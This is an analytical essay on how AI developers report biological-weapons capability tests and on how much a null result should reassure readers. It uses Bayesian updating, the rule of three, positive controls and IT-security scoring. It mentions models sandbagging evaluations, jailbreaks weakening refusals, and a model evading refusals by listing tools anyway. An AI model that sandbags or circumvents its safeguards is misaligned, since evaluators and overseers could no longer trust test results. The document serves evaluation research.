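# Effort, expertise and access behind withheld findings on AI and biological weapons

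## What is disclosed when the evidence is withheld?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release to find out whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon. Some also bring in outside evaluators. The developer then publishes a system card, a report on the new model and its safety tests. The card gives a verdict, for instance that the model falls below the company's threshold for dangerous biological capability. The company keeps much of the evidence behind that verdict private, and often tells readers instead who did the testing, for how long, and on which version of the model.

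Without the evidence, a verdict is hardest to judge when it rests on a null result, meaning a test in which the dangerous capability did not appear. The model may lack the capability, or the testers may not have looked hard enough, and readers can't tell which from the published verdict.

### Three kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts most biological tests by method into benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled studies. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually graded by machine and easy to repeat, so scores can be compared across models. A typical example is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks all the true ones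 and no false ones. The 36 virologists whom SecureBio recruited scored 22.1% on average, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Red-teaming is open-ended testing in which people, usually experts, talk with the model, adapt to its answers and try to get harmful help from it. The result is mostly a judgement.

An uplift study, the usual controlled study in this field, measures people's performance instead of the model's. Researchers give one group the model and another only ordinary resources such as internet search, then compare how well each group does at a task, on paper or in a laboratory. In one small study of this kind, Anthropic found that novices with its newest model at the time did somewhat better at weapons-related tasks than novices without it. Even the best plan from a participant with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

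A description of process matters more for red-teaming than for benchmarks or uplift studies. When a benchmark's questions are withheld, readers can still learn the score, the number of questions and how human experts did. For an uplift study, they can still learn the sample size and the difference between groups. When red-teaming transcripts are withheld, readers get little more than a judgement and some facts about the people who made it. There is also less agreement on how to report red-teaming. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, but its first version focuses on benchmarks because the other methods raise reporting questions of their own.

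### What a capability threshold is

A developer reaches a verdict by comparing test results with a capability threshold, a description written in advance of something a model could do, or help a person do, that would meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help towards making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could carry out the whole production of a threat without human intervention. OpenAI commits to having strong safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches High, and to halting further development at Critical until it has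 specified safeguards that would be good enough.

Anthropic has a similar pair of thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns help for people with basic training who want to make a known weapon, and CB-2 concerns replacing the rare expert talent that a novel weapon would require. Most companies' frameworks contain some version of the novice threshold, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

No test measures either threshold directly, because nobody will let a novice try to build a weapon. Developers run proxy tests instead. OpenAI gives each proxy an "indicative threshold", a score that would count as a warning. For the virology questions it is 31%, roughly the level of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI says that choosing warning scores for its newer tests of Critical capability is difficult, and it based three of the four scores on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.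 Even a reader who had every score would therefore have to rely on someone's judgement about what the scores mean.

### Why the evidence stays private

The most obvious reason to withhold evidence is that publishing it could be dangerous. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* distinguishes information hazards, where the published content could help an attacker, from attention hazards, where publication points people towards a kind of misuse they might not have considered. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of hazardous content: how to acquire weapons, how to accomplish critical parts of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. A red-teaming transcript in which the model answered well could contain all three. One in which the model failed seems safer to publish, but the expert's questions may still show which steps an expert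 considers hard.

Another reason to withhold test questions is contamination. Questions that reach the internet can end up in training data, and a later model may then answer from memory. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes one set of multiple-choice questions as uncontaminated because the company built it in-house with a partner, Gryphon Scientific, and never published it. Contamination mostly pushes scores up, so it is a poor explanation for a null result. The risk of contamination justifies keeping the questions secret, but not how the test was run.

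Commercial secrecy is another reason for withholding evidence. Some methods and question sets are valuable to the firms that made them, and some of the data belongs to third parties. One of OpenAI's tests of Critical capability, for example, uses unpublished laboratory measurements from Velocity Bio, a company that generates data for drug discovery.

In practice these reasons are hard to separate. OpenAI calls one of its protein datasets "proprietary, non-contaminated", and a reader cannot tell whether commercial interest or the need to avoid contamination keeps it private. The reason for withholding material affects who else could review it. A firm could show a commercially sensitive dataset to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, but instructions for a weapon would need a reviewer with secure facilities, perhaps a government institute.

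### Access, effort and expertise

A process disclosure is a public statement of how a test was done, made while some or all of its evidence is withheld. The Frontier Model Forum suggests in a footnote that developers could publish the number of hours they spent enhancing a model for a test and share the techniques only with trusted readers.

Such statements describe the testers' access, effort and expertise. Access covers which version of the model the testers had, which safeguards were on, and how long they could use it. Safeguards here means anything that stops a model from giving dangerous help, including refusals learned in training and separate filters on inputs and outputs. Effort covers the hours spent, the number of attempts, and elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Elicitation can involve careful prompting, tools or extra training. Expertise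 covers how many testers there were, what laboratory experience they had, and whether they knew how to get the most out of a language model.

Strength in one group does not make up for weakness in another. For example, thirty years of laboratory experience is of limited use to a tester if the model refuses to discuss the subject.

### Twenty-two hours with GPT-5.5

In April 2026 SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (saved versions of the model while it was still in development). Besides running benchmarks, its experts held open-ended conversations with the models. SecureBio describes these conversations in a single sentence: three of its PhDs, with a combined 36 years of laboratory work on viruses and microbes, spent a total of about 22 hours on "manual interaction with the test models". That description is fairly informative, but it still leaves a surprising amount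 open.

The three PhDs belong to SecureBio's own team, so the judgement did not come from OpenAI's staff. Their doctorates are evidence of research training, but not of skill with language models. Three is also a small number, and SecureBio does not explain whether they covered the same topics or divided them up. Their specialisms differ, so many topics may have had only one qualified person looking at them.

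The 36 years of experience average 12 per person, but the total could describe three mid-career scientists or one veteran and two people who had just finished their doctorates. SecureBio also lists the testers' fields, which is more useful than the total. The list includes virus evolution, the spread of viruses from animals to people, the genetic engineering of pathogenic human viruses, and experimental models for high-containment laboratories. It doesn't include growing an agent in quantity, stabilising it or releasing it, all of which the Frontier Model Forum counts among the steps towards a weapon. The testers may know about those steps, but readers can't assume so from the list.

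Twenty-two hours split between three experts is about seven hours and twenty minutes each, or one working day. In that time, they had to test two checkpoints for both how willing the models were to answer risky questions and how much they knew. If the time was split evenly, each expert had less than four hours with each checkpoint. SecureBio does not report the actual split or the number of conversations. It is also unclear whether the hours include checking the models' answers against the scientific literature, which can easily take longer than the conversation.

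The 22 hours of "manual interaction" cover conversations but not the automated benchmarks, so they are only part of the effort that went into the assessment. SecureBio notes that it did not focus on concerted jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model out of its refusals), although harmless-sounding framings did sometimes weaken the refusals.

The important facts about "the test models" are elsewhere in the report. SecureBio had access from 2 to 9 April. OpenAI had turned off the separate filter for biological content, but the models kept the refusals they had learned in training. Those refusals made it hard for two of the three experts to establish how much the models knew about the experts' own areas of virology. An unknown share of the 22 hours therefore went on questions that the models would not fully answer. I think this would be the most useful fact for anyone weighing the exercise, but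 it is missing from the sentence with the impressive numbers.

SecureBio reported that the models scored higher than the human experts on the benchmarks. In conversation, one checkpoint also proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study that was still unpublished. SecureBio concluded that the models' potential to help expert actors with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". It published these conclusions but withheld details. For example, where it quotes a refusal that still contained useful advice, it replaces the dangerous objective and the names of the tools with brackets.

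The time spent testing matters less when the finding is positive, as it is here. If an expert sees the model give a strong answer, the model has the capability, whether it took one hour to find or a hundred. If the three experts had found nothing, a reader would have needed to know much more about those 22 hours.

### Anthropic's 150 hours

The practice of reporting expert time dates back to at least July 2023, when Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* described a six-month project in which the company spent "more than 150 hours" with biosecurity experts probing its model for harmful biological information. Anthropic called the detailed findings highly sensitive and published only the general lessons.

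Anthropic disclosed that the experts used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that applied to the public version, but it did not name the model. It gave the number of hours spent but did not make clear whose hours these were. They could be the experts' own hours added together, or the length of the sessions that Anthropic's staff held with them. Anthropic added that the experts had learned to jailbreak the model, and suggested that a project of this kind needs 100 hours or more. It described their expertise only in general terms, as "top biosecurity experts" and people with decades of experience, and did not say how many there were or list their fields.

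Anthropic's 150 hours and SecureBio's 22 come from different kinds of projects, so the earlier test was not necessarily about seven times as thorough. SecureBio assessed one forthcoming model within an eight-day window. Anthropic ran a research project in which the experts also helped define what kinds of information would be dangerous and the company developed new quantitative tests. It is unknown how much of the 150 hours went into that work.

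Anthropic found that its models could sometimes produce detailed, accurate knowledge at an expert level, and it thought that models without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work. It judged the effect small at the time but growing, and worried that the risk could become real within two to three years.

### Where developers now claim null results

That period ended in July 2026, when OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and treated all three models in the family as High in biology. It treated GPT-6 Astra the same way in September, after the model passed the warning score on three of the four tests for that level. The company describes this as a precaution, and further laboratory studies could change its mind. Still, a developer that treats a model as High is relying on safeguards and no longer claiming a null result at the novice threshold.

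Developers now report null results for a higher level of capability than before. Astra fell short of the warning score on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for Critical capability, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. It cautions that these results are a lower bound, since more prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal more capability than its testers saw. Anthropic similarly judged that its Mythos 5 model did not cross the CB-2 line, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

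Null results at this level are harder for an outsider to check. When a weak model fails an easy benchmark, the failure is good evidence that it lacks the skill. But leading models now beat most experts on several of the older question sets, so those sets can no longer support a null result, which must rest instead on newer tests with provisional warning scores and on the opinions of specialists. An outside *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with Anthropic's verdict on the public evidence, but found that it depended "inordinately" on subjective assessments by a small number of experts. The conversations behind such assessments concern novel weapons, and are probably among the last things a developer would publish.

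## How much should a null result change a reader's mind?

How much a null result should change a reader's mind depends on the test's detection probability, which is the chance that the test would find a dangerous capability if the model had it. If the test would almost always find the capability, a null result is strong evidence that the model lacks it. If the test would usually miss it, most models will produce a null result whether or not they are dangerous, and the reader learns very little. Access, effort and expertise matter because they help the reader estimate the detection probability, which developers almost never publish.

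### Updating on a null result

Suppose a reader thinks, before seeing any test, that a new model has a 30% chance of having the dangerous capability. This starting belief is called the prior. Of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous and 700 would not. A test with a detection probability of 0.5 would catch 150 of the dangerous models and miss the other 150. If the test never raises a false alarm, all 700 harmless models would pass too. Of the 850 null results, 150, or about 18%, would come from dangerous models.

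Bayes' rule does the same count for any numbers. With p for the prior and d for the detection probability:

chance that the model is dangerous, given a null result = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The top of the fraction is the chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it. The bottom is that chance plus the chance that the model is harmless, since a harmless model always gives a null result. With a prior of 30% and a detection probability of 0.9, the chance that the model is dangerous after a null result is 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%. With a detection probability of 0.2, it is 0.24 / 0.94, or about 26%, only slightly below the prior.

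| Prior | After a null, d = 0.9 | After a null, d = 0.5 | After a null, d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| 30% | 4% | 18% | 26% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% | 44% |

The final probabilities in this table depend heavily on the prior. A reader who starts at 10% and sees a null result from a weak test ends up at 8%, slightly more reassured than a reader who starts at 50% and sees one from a strong test. So a developer can be quite confident in a verdict mainly because it was confident beforehand. The prior should also rise as models improve. If the last model came close to a threshold, the same null result on the same test leaves more doubt about the next one.

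The rule is simpler in odds. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, and a null result multiplies those odds by (1 − d), where d is the detection probability. If d is 0.9, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were, whatever the prior. Readers who disagree about the prior can still agree on this factor, so it is more useful to publish than a verdict.

The calculation so far assumes no false alarms, but in practice an expert might mistake a fluent but unworkable plan for a good one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the more general factor, (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀), where q₁ is the detection probability and q₀ is the chance of a false alarm on an acceptable model. With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.1, the reader who began at 30% ends at about 5% instead of 4%, so a low false-alarm rate makes little difference. With q₀ at 0.85, the same reader ends at 22%. If the two rates are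 equal, the null result should not change the reader's estimate. Ignoring false alarms always makes a null result seem like stronger evidence than it is, so the figures in the table are the best case.

Whether a 4% or 18% chance of danger is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kaur compares the harm from releasing an unsafe model with the harm from an unnecessary delay. If the unsafe release is 100 times as harmful, release makes sense only when the odds of danger are below 1 to 100. A reader with a 30% prior would then need a test with a detection probability of about 98%. If the unsafe release is only ten times as harmful, 77% is enough. For biological weapons, the higher ratio seems more accurate, and may still be too low.

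### Why hours alone do not settle it

The number of hours spent is the easiest fact about a test to publish, but it isn't enough to judge the test's strength. To estimate the probability that the test would have detected a capability, a reader also needs to know how long that capability would take to find.

The simplest model of a search has finds arriving at a constant rate. Let m be the average number of hours until the first find, in a model that does have the capability. Cut the testing time into very short slices. Each slice carries the same small chance of a find, and the chance of getting through all of them without one is the product of the chances for each slice. As the slices shrink, that product approaches e^(−t/m), where t is the total number of hours and e is about 2.718. So the detection probability is:

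d = 1 − e^(−t/m)

Here is what the formula gives for 22 hours, the time SecureBio's three experts spent in conversation with GPT-5.5, if the search had found nothing:

| Average time to a find | Detection probability in 22 hours | Chance of danger after a null (prior 30%) | Hours needed for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 89% | 5% | 23 |
| 50 hours | 36% | 22% | 115 |
| 200 hours | 10% | 28% | 461 |

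A null result from the same 22 hours of testing can be nearly decisive or nearly worthless, depending on how long a find takes on average. That average depends on how well hidden the model's knowledge is, which safeguards are running, and how good the testers are at both biology and prompting. A published total of hours doesn't include this information.

A reader who has no idea which row applies can average over them. If the 10-hour and 200-hour cases seem equally likely, the overall detection probability is about 50%, and a null result lowers the reader's probability that the model is dangerous to 18%. Another 22 hours of the same testing would help much less. If the model is dangerous and the first search found nothing, the slow case is far more likely than the fast one, so the second search has only about a 19% chance of success. Doubling the hours raises the total detection probability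 from 50% to 59%.

The calculation assumes a constant rate, but the rate probably varies in real searches. It may rise over the first few hours as testers learn which framings work, and it may fall later once they have used up their best ideas. Refusals also use up time, and if they take up half of the 22 hours, the detection probability in the 10-hour case drops from 89% to 67%.

There may also be a ceiling that extra hours can't lift. Some capabilities might only appear when the model has a particular tool, or after extra training that the testers didn't do. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the testers' setup could never bring out the capability. The detection probability then stays below 60% however long they work, and a reader who began at 30% can't get below about 15%. (The evidence on how much elicitation changes scores suggests that this is a practical worry, and not only a theoretical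 one.)

### Testers who share methods

The number of testers can also mislead. If three testers each have an independent 48% chance of finding a capability, at least one will succeed 86% of the time. That figure is probably lower for testers from the same team, because they have often read the same literature and learned the same prompting tricks, and they talk to each other.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the team's shared approach can work on this model. If it can, each tester has an 80% chance of finding the capability. One tester alone still has a 48% chance, as before, but all three together have only a 60% chance, and so would ten, because extra testers help only if the approach can work. For the reader with a 30% prior, a null result from the three independent testers lowers that probability to about 6%, while a null result from the three who share an approach lowers it to about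 15%.

Kaur applies a stricter standard, under which a repeat is independent only if a different person starts again with no shared information. By that standard, an expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run one trial. Three colleagues who compare notes during the same week have run something close to one.

Testers who divide up the subject can cover more ground, but nobody checks each tester's null result. For example, a specialist in virus evolution and a specialist in high-containment work may each look where the other wouldn't. If the first would miss a capability in her own field half the time, the second does nothing to reduce that chance. How much a null result should change a reader's mind therefore depends partly on whether the testers overlapped or split the work, and on how skilled each one was in their assigned part.

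### Zero successes in n tries

Benchmarks and automated attacks produce a count rather than a judgement, such as zero dangerous answers in n tries. Medicine has a well-known rule for interpreting such results. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember a formula that the statistician Hanley had published in 1983. If a complication has occurred in none of n patients, the surgeon can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most 3/n. After 30 operations without the complication, the risk could still be as high as 10%.

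The "rule of three" comes from a calculation. If each try succeeds with probability r, the chance of no successes in n independent tries is (1 − r)^n. The upper limit on r is the value that makes this chance 5%. For small r, the chance is close to e^(−rn), and e^(−3) is about 5%, so the upper limit is about 3/n. Kaur calculates the exact limit for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174.

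At that rate, an attacker who made 520 tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The same holds for any n, because the rule sets the limit at the rate that would give n tries a 95% chance of at least one success. Without further assumptions, a null result therefore can't rule out that an attacker would succeed by making as many tries as the testers did. The attacker would still have to recognise the good answer among the bad ones, which is a real obstacle for a novice but less of one for an expert.

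The same rule applies to hours in the search-time model. If testers find nothing in 22 hours, they can be 95% confident that the average time to a find is more than about 7 hours, a third of the time they spent, but they cannot rule out an average of 8 hours.

For a handful of tries, 3/n is too crude and the exact formula is better. Three independent expert campaigns that find nothing are compatible with a success rate of up to 63% per campaign, and a single campaign that finds nothing is compatible with a rate of up to 95%. Kaur counts expert red-teaming by whole campaigns, and at that level almost no published null result has enough repeats for the rule to give a useful upper limit.

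The rule also requires that the tries be independent, have two possible outcomes and have a constant probability of success, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* explains. Tests on language models often violate these conditions.

Independence is the easiest condition to violate. Test writers commonly write a few templates and then paraphrase them, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how alike the answers within a family are. With families of ten and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur regards this as a rough guide and recommends a fuller statistical model for the published figure. In an extreme case, a model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging)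 will fail every try for the same reason, so all the tries amount to a single observation.

The limit also applies only to attempts like the ones the testers made. A rate of zero on the testers' questions places no limit on the rate for an attacker who asks different questions, has a stolen copy of the model, or uses a new jailbreak.

Graders can also miss successes. *What if we find nothing* (2025) addresses the same problem in planning surveys for signs of life on distant planets, where an instrument can fail to detect a sign that is there. If observers are 80% sure of each observation, the paper assumes that, at worst, a fifth of their negatives are wrong. In a biological test, a grader who recognises only 80% of the useful answers raises the upper limit by a quarter, from 3/n to 3.75/n. Graders may recognise fewer than 80%, because it is hard to judge whether an unfamiliar laboratory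 plan would work.

Readers can also misuse the rule in a way that overstates the risk, by treating the upper limit as the best estimate when it is a worst case. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such limits, as they might for the separate steps of an attack. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" instead of conservative, by stating a prior based on what is already known and then updating it. This is sensible advice for a new AI model, because the developer usually knows a great deal about its predecessor.

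Kaur uses the Bayesian approach to work out which harms a benchmark can address. The paper compares a model that gives harmful answers at some rate with a model that does so half as often. Suppose a reader starts out 30% confident that the model being tested is the worse one, and it then gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. If the higher rate is 1%, the reader's confidence would fall to about 3%, but if it is 0.1%, it would fall only to 25%. Nobody knows how often a model with dangerous biological skill would show it in response to a random test prompt, and Kaur does not claim to. If the rate is very low, though, no benchmark of practical size will settle which of the two models is being tested.

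Expert testing looks much better in this framework. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a single expert campaign that would detect an unsafe model 90% of the time and give a false alarm 10% of the time provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts at the 0.1% rate. Those percentages are invented, and someone would have to measure them for a real campaign.

### Positive controls

The direct way to measure a detection probability is to run the same test on a model known to have the capability. Laboratories routinely check diagnostic kits this way. Alongside the patient's sample they run a positive control, which is a sample known to contain the virus, and if the kit misses it, they throw out the negative results.

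For a red-teaming exercise, the control would be a capable model tested by equally skilled people for the same number of hours, with the same tools and safeguards. Ideally the testers wouldn't know which model was the control, since they might search harder if they knew there was something to find. If they find nothing in the control, a null result on the new model means very little. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but that almost none report how often their tests succeed on them, and argues that without this rate "a null result cannot be weighed at all". That is too strong, since a reader can still use the process to guess how much weight the result deserves, though only to guess.

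One successful control is encouraging, but it gives only a rough idea of the detection probability. The reasoning behind the rule of three also applies to successes. If testers find the capability in five control runs out of five, they can be 95% confident only that the detection probability is above 55%. To be that confident that it is above 90%, they would need 29 successes out of 29. At 22 hours each, those runs would take 638 hours of expert time before anyone tested the new model. Controls are much easier to repeat on automated benchmarks, where a rerun takes little more than computing time.

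Developers already do something similar. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) advises comparing results with known reference points and checking whether a low score reflects a lack of skill or comes from refusals or sandbagging. Developers often compare a new model with an older one they have already judged safe enough to release. This can reveal false alarms and show that the new model is weaker than something already available. But the older model is closer to a negative control, so the comparison can't show that the test would catch a dangerous model.

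Finding a suitable control is a more serious difficulty. For the novice threshold, the models that OpenAI treats as High in biology are imperfect candidates, since that label is only a precaution. For the higher thresholds, where developers now report their null results, nobody has publicly described a model as having the capability. A developer could try to train one on purpose, but if it succeeded, it would have created the capability it is worried about.

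As a safer substitute, the developer could train a copy of the model on an obscure but harmless laboratory method and see whether testers who haven't been told about the method discover it. This would at least show whether their questioning brings out specialised knowledge. It would be weaker evidence of whether their questioning would reveal an ability to devise something new, which is what the higher thresholds are about.

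Any control also has to behave like the model under test. If the control answers freely while the new model refuses or sandbags, the test will detect more in the control, and the measured detection probability will be too high. Kaur considers this the most serious form of the sandbagging problem. The measured rate also goes out of date. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, because prompting methods and tools often improve quickly after a model's release. Even a test that found everything an attacker could draw out in April may miss capabilities that newer methods can draw out in October.

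### The points system in IT security

Without controls, a reader has to estimate the strength of a test from facts about how it was done. IT security has an established way to score such facts. The Common Criteria (2022) are international rules for evaluating the security of products such as network equipment, and their official methodology includes a table for calculating "attack potential", the resources an attacker would need for a particular attack.

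| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to a fortnight 2; up to a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; anything longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
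| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

"Knowledge of the target" ranges from facts on the internet to secrets known to a few people at the developer. "Opportunity" covers how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many samples they need. If the attacker could never get enough access, the evaluators treat the attack as infeasible and give it no score.

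Evaluators add up the points, and the total determines how much potential an attacker needs to carry out the attack: 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High.

Suppose evaluators break into a network device. The attack takes an expert (6 points) three weeks (4) and relies on documents that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3). It also needs a couple of weeks' access to the device (4) and specialised equipment (4). The total of 21 falls in the High band. If the manufacturer claimed that the device resists attackers with High potential, the device fails. The evaluators can still say that it resists Moderate ones, provided no attack with a lower total worked.

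The Common Criteria methodology gives a simpler example, in which an attacker guesses a four-digit pass number with no repeated digits. There are 5,040 such numbers, or 5,026 after removing simple runs such as 4567. A locking feature limits the attacker to about one guess a minute, so the average attack takes about 42 hours. It requires no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment. According to the table, an attack lasting a few days scores 1 and easy access adds another 1, but the document gives a total of 1. The missing point makes no practical difference, but scores depend on evaluators' judgement even in a textbook example.

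The scheme scores only attacks that worked. When evaluators find no attack that works, they report which class of attacker the product withstands, after playing the part of that attacker in their tests. "No dangerous capability found" would be a more useful verdict if it came with a similar statement, for example that the testers had worked with the resources of a well-funded group for three months.

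Some of the definitions would also transfer well. Several proficient people still count only as "proficient". A team counts as "multiple experts" only if its members have expertise in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography, so three virologists would probably score the same as one. At the higher levels of testing, the Common Criteria also require evaluators to summarize their effort, including the approach, the configuration they tested and the depth of the work. The evaluators keep separate test records, detailed enough for another evaluator to repeat the tests.

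The Common Criteria methodology describes its weights as "not mathematically proven" and says that they may need adjusting for each technology. Evaluators in IT security have adjusted them repeatedly. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), written for the European Union's certification scheme, covers equipment such as payment terminals. It scores the work of devising an attack separately from the work of repeating it, and adds the two. Needing an expert adds 2 points for devising the attack and 3 for repeating it, instead of a single 6. A product counts as resistant to attackers with High potential only if every successful attack on it scores at least 35, compared with 25 on the generic scale. Smartcards also have their own tables, according to GlobalPlatform (2026).

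ENISA bases its numbers on experience evaluating these devices and on advice from industry. Biology has no comparable record. An evaluator who breaks into a payment terminal knows that the attack worked, how long it took and what equipment it needed, but a biologist who gets a promising plan from a model can't build the weapon to check that it works. Without confirmed successes and failures, evaluators have no basis for deciding whether a month of testing should count for more than an extra expert, or by how much.

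Adding the points together causes another problem. The Common Criteria treat the factors as partial substitutes, so an attacker with more expertise may need less time. This is reasonable for an attack that is known to work, but a test of a model can fail completely because one element is missing. Suppose an expert spends seven months questioning a model that refuses to discuss biology. The expertise earns 6 points and the time earns 19. The total of 25 is Beyond High on the generic scale, although the test had almost no chance of finding anything.

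## Which version of the model was tested, and for how long?

A developer that brings in outside testers decides which version of the model they can use, what they can do with it and when their access ends. These decisions limit what the test can detect. If the testers' version never outputs certain knowledge, they can't draw it out, however skilled they are or however long they have. Readers who know the terms of access can work out which errors the testers avoided and which could still explain a null result.

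### Early checkpoint or launch version

Training can continue until shortly before release, so outside testers may receive a checkpoint that differs from the released model. If they find nothing dangerous in it, they still have no direct evidence about skills the model gained later.

SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 ended two weeks before OpenAI published the model's system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the tested checkpoints as slightly different from the deployed model, and adds that SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on the deployed version. The size of the difference is unclear. SecureBio scored the later of its two April checkpoints at 53.2% on World-Class Biology, its test of 96 open-ended questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists GPT-5.5 at 59.7% on the same test. Further training, different settings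 or a change in grading may account for the rise.

Testing the launch version removes this error, if the testers have that version. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for a checkpoint "stated to be the representative launch candidate". That wording is suitably careful, because testers who use a model through the developer's servers can't easily confirm which version it is.

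### Filters and trained refusals

A developer can switch off the filter for testers without changing the model. Trained refusals are part of the model, so the developer must prepare another version to remove them. SecureBio calls a version with neither safeguard "railfree" or "helpful-only".

Switching off the filter removes errors caused by the filter blocking answers that the model would have given. Using a helpful-only version also removes errors caused by the model refusing questions it could answer. SecureBio's assessments of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show how much these refusals can affect test results.

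GPT-5.5 was tested with only the filter turned off. The model could still refuse questions, but it refused hardly any on SecureBio's four knowledge tests, so refusals made almost no difference to the results.

| Test | GPT-5.5, April checkpoint | Share refused | GPT-5.6 Sol, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | none | 53.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | none | 60.0% |
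| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 0.1% | 68.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 53.2% | 4.9% | 68.3% |

The refusals appeared when SecureBio asked the model to carry out work instead of answering questions. One of its tests, ABLE, gives a model nine tasks in designing a protein with specialised biological software, towards a goal that could be misused. GPT-5.5 often refused on most of the tasks. After correcting for refusals, SecureBio judged that the model performed about as well as other leading models, but said it was difficult to draw conclusions from so few runs without a refusal.

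Some refusals also contained the answer. In one ABLE task, the model declined to recommend a design tool for the stated purpose, then listed several suitable tools as general information. In another, the model stated a refusal in every run but still earned some credit. Graders who count every refusal as a failure will miss such cases, as will readers who assume that a refusal reveals nothing.

SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, a launch candidate with trained refusals and a railfree version. The launch candidate did better than any earlier model on every ABLE task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning steps. The two versions differed most on a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, which the launch candidate refused outright. The railfree version set a new high score on that task, although SecureBio thought its approach would be inconvenient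 for a malicious actor in practice.

A tester who had only the launch candidate would have seen no evidence of this skill. More hours would probably not have helped unless the tester found a way around the refusal. In the search-time model, the refusal caps the probability of detection, and access to a version without guardrails lifts that cap.

Outside testers of the same model don't always get the same access. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both a launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals. CAISI tested whether the model could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. According to OpenAI, the tests did not indicate a broad increase in such capabilities over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. Refusals are less likely to explain this null result than they would be to explain one from SecureBio's checkpoints,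 but they remain a possible explanation because the reduced-refusal checkpoint may still have refused some requests.

The changes that remove refusals from a helpful-only version may also affect its skills. OpenAI ran three of its newer tests of Critical capability on both the ordinary GPT-6 Astra and a helpful-only version. The helpful-only version did worse at predicting how mutations change a human protein (0.35 against 0.40), but slightly better at ranking how well certain coronaviruses enter cells (0.45 against 0.42) and at forecasting mutations in viruses that infect bacteria. None of these scores came near the warning level, so the choice of version did not affect the verdict. For the protein test, OpenAI reports the higher of the two results, which is sensible when either version might underperform.

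### How to score a refusal

When a model refuses part of a test, someone has to decide what the refusals are worth. Evaluators use three methods:

- A raw score counts every refusal as a wrong answer.
- SecureBio's refusal-corrected score leaves the refused questions out.
- OpenAI's refusal-adjusted score counts them all as correct, which gives an upper bound.

Let r be the share of questions refused and a the model's accuracy on the rest. Let b be the accuracy it would have had on the refused questions, which nobody observes. The score the testers want is:

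true score = (1 − r)a + rb

The raw score sets b to 0, OpenAI's method sets it to 1, and SecureBio's sets it to a. SecureBio's score is off by r(a − b), so it is too high if the model refuses the harder questions and too low if it refuses questions it could have answered easily. The error grows with the share refused.

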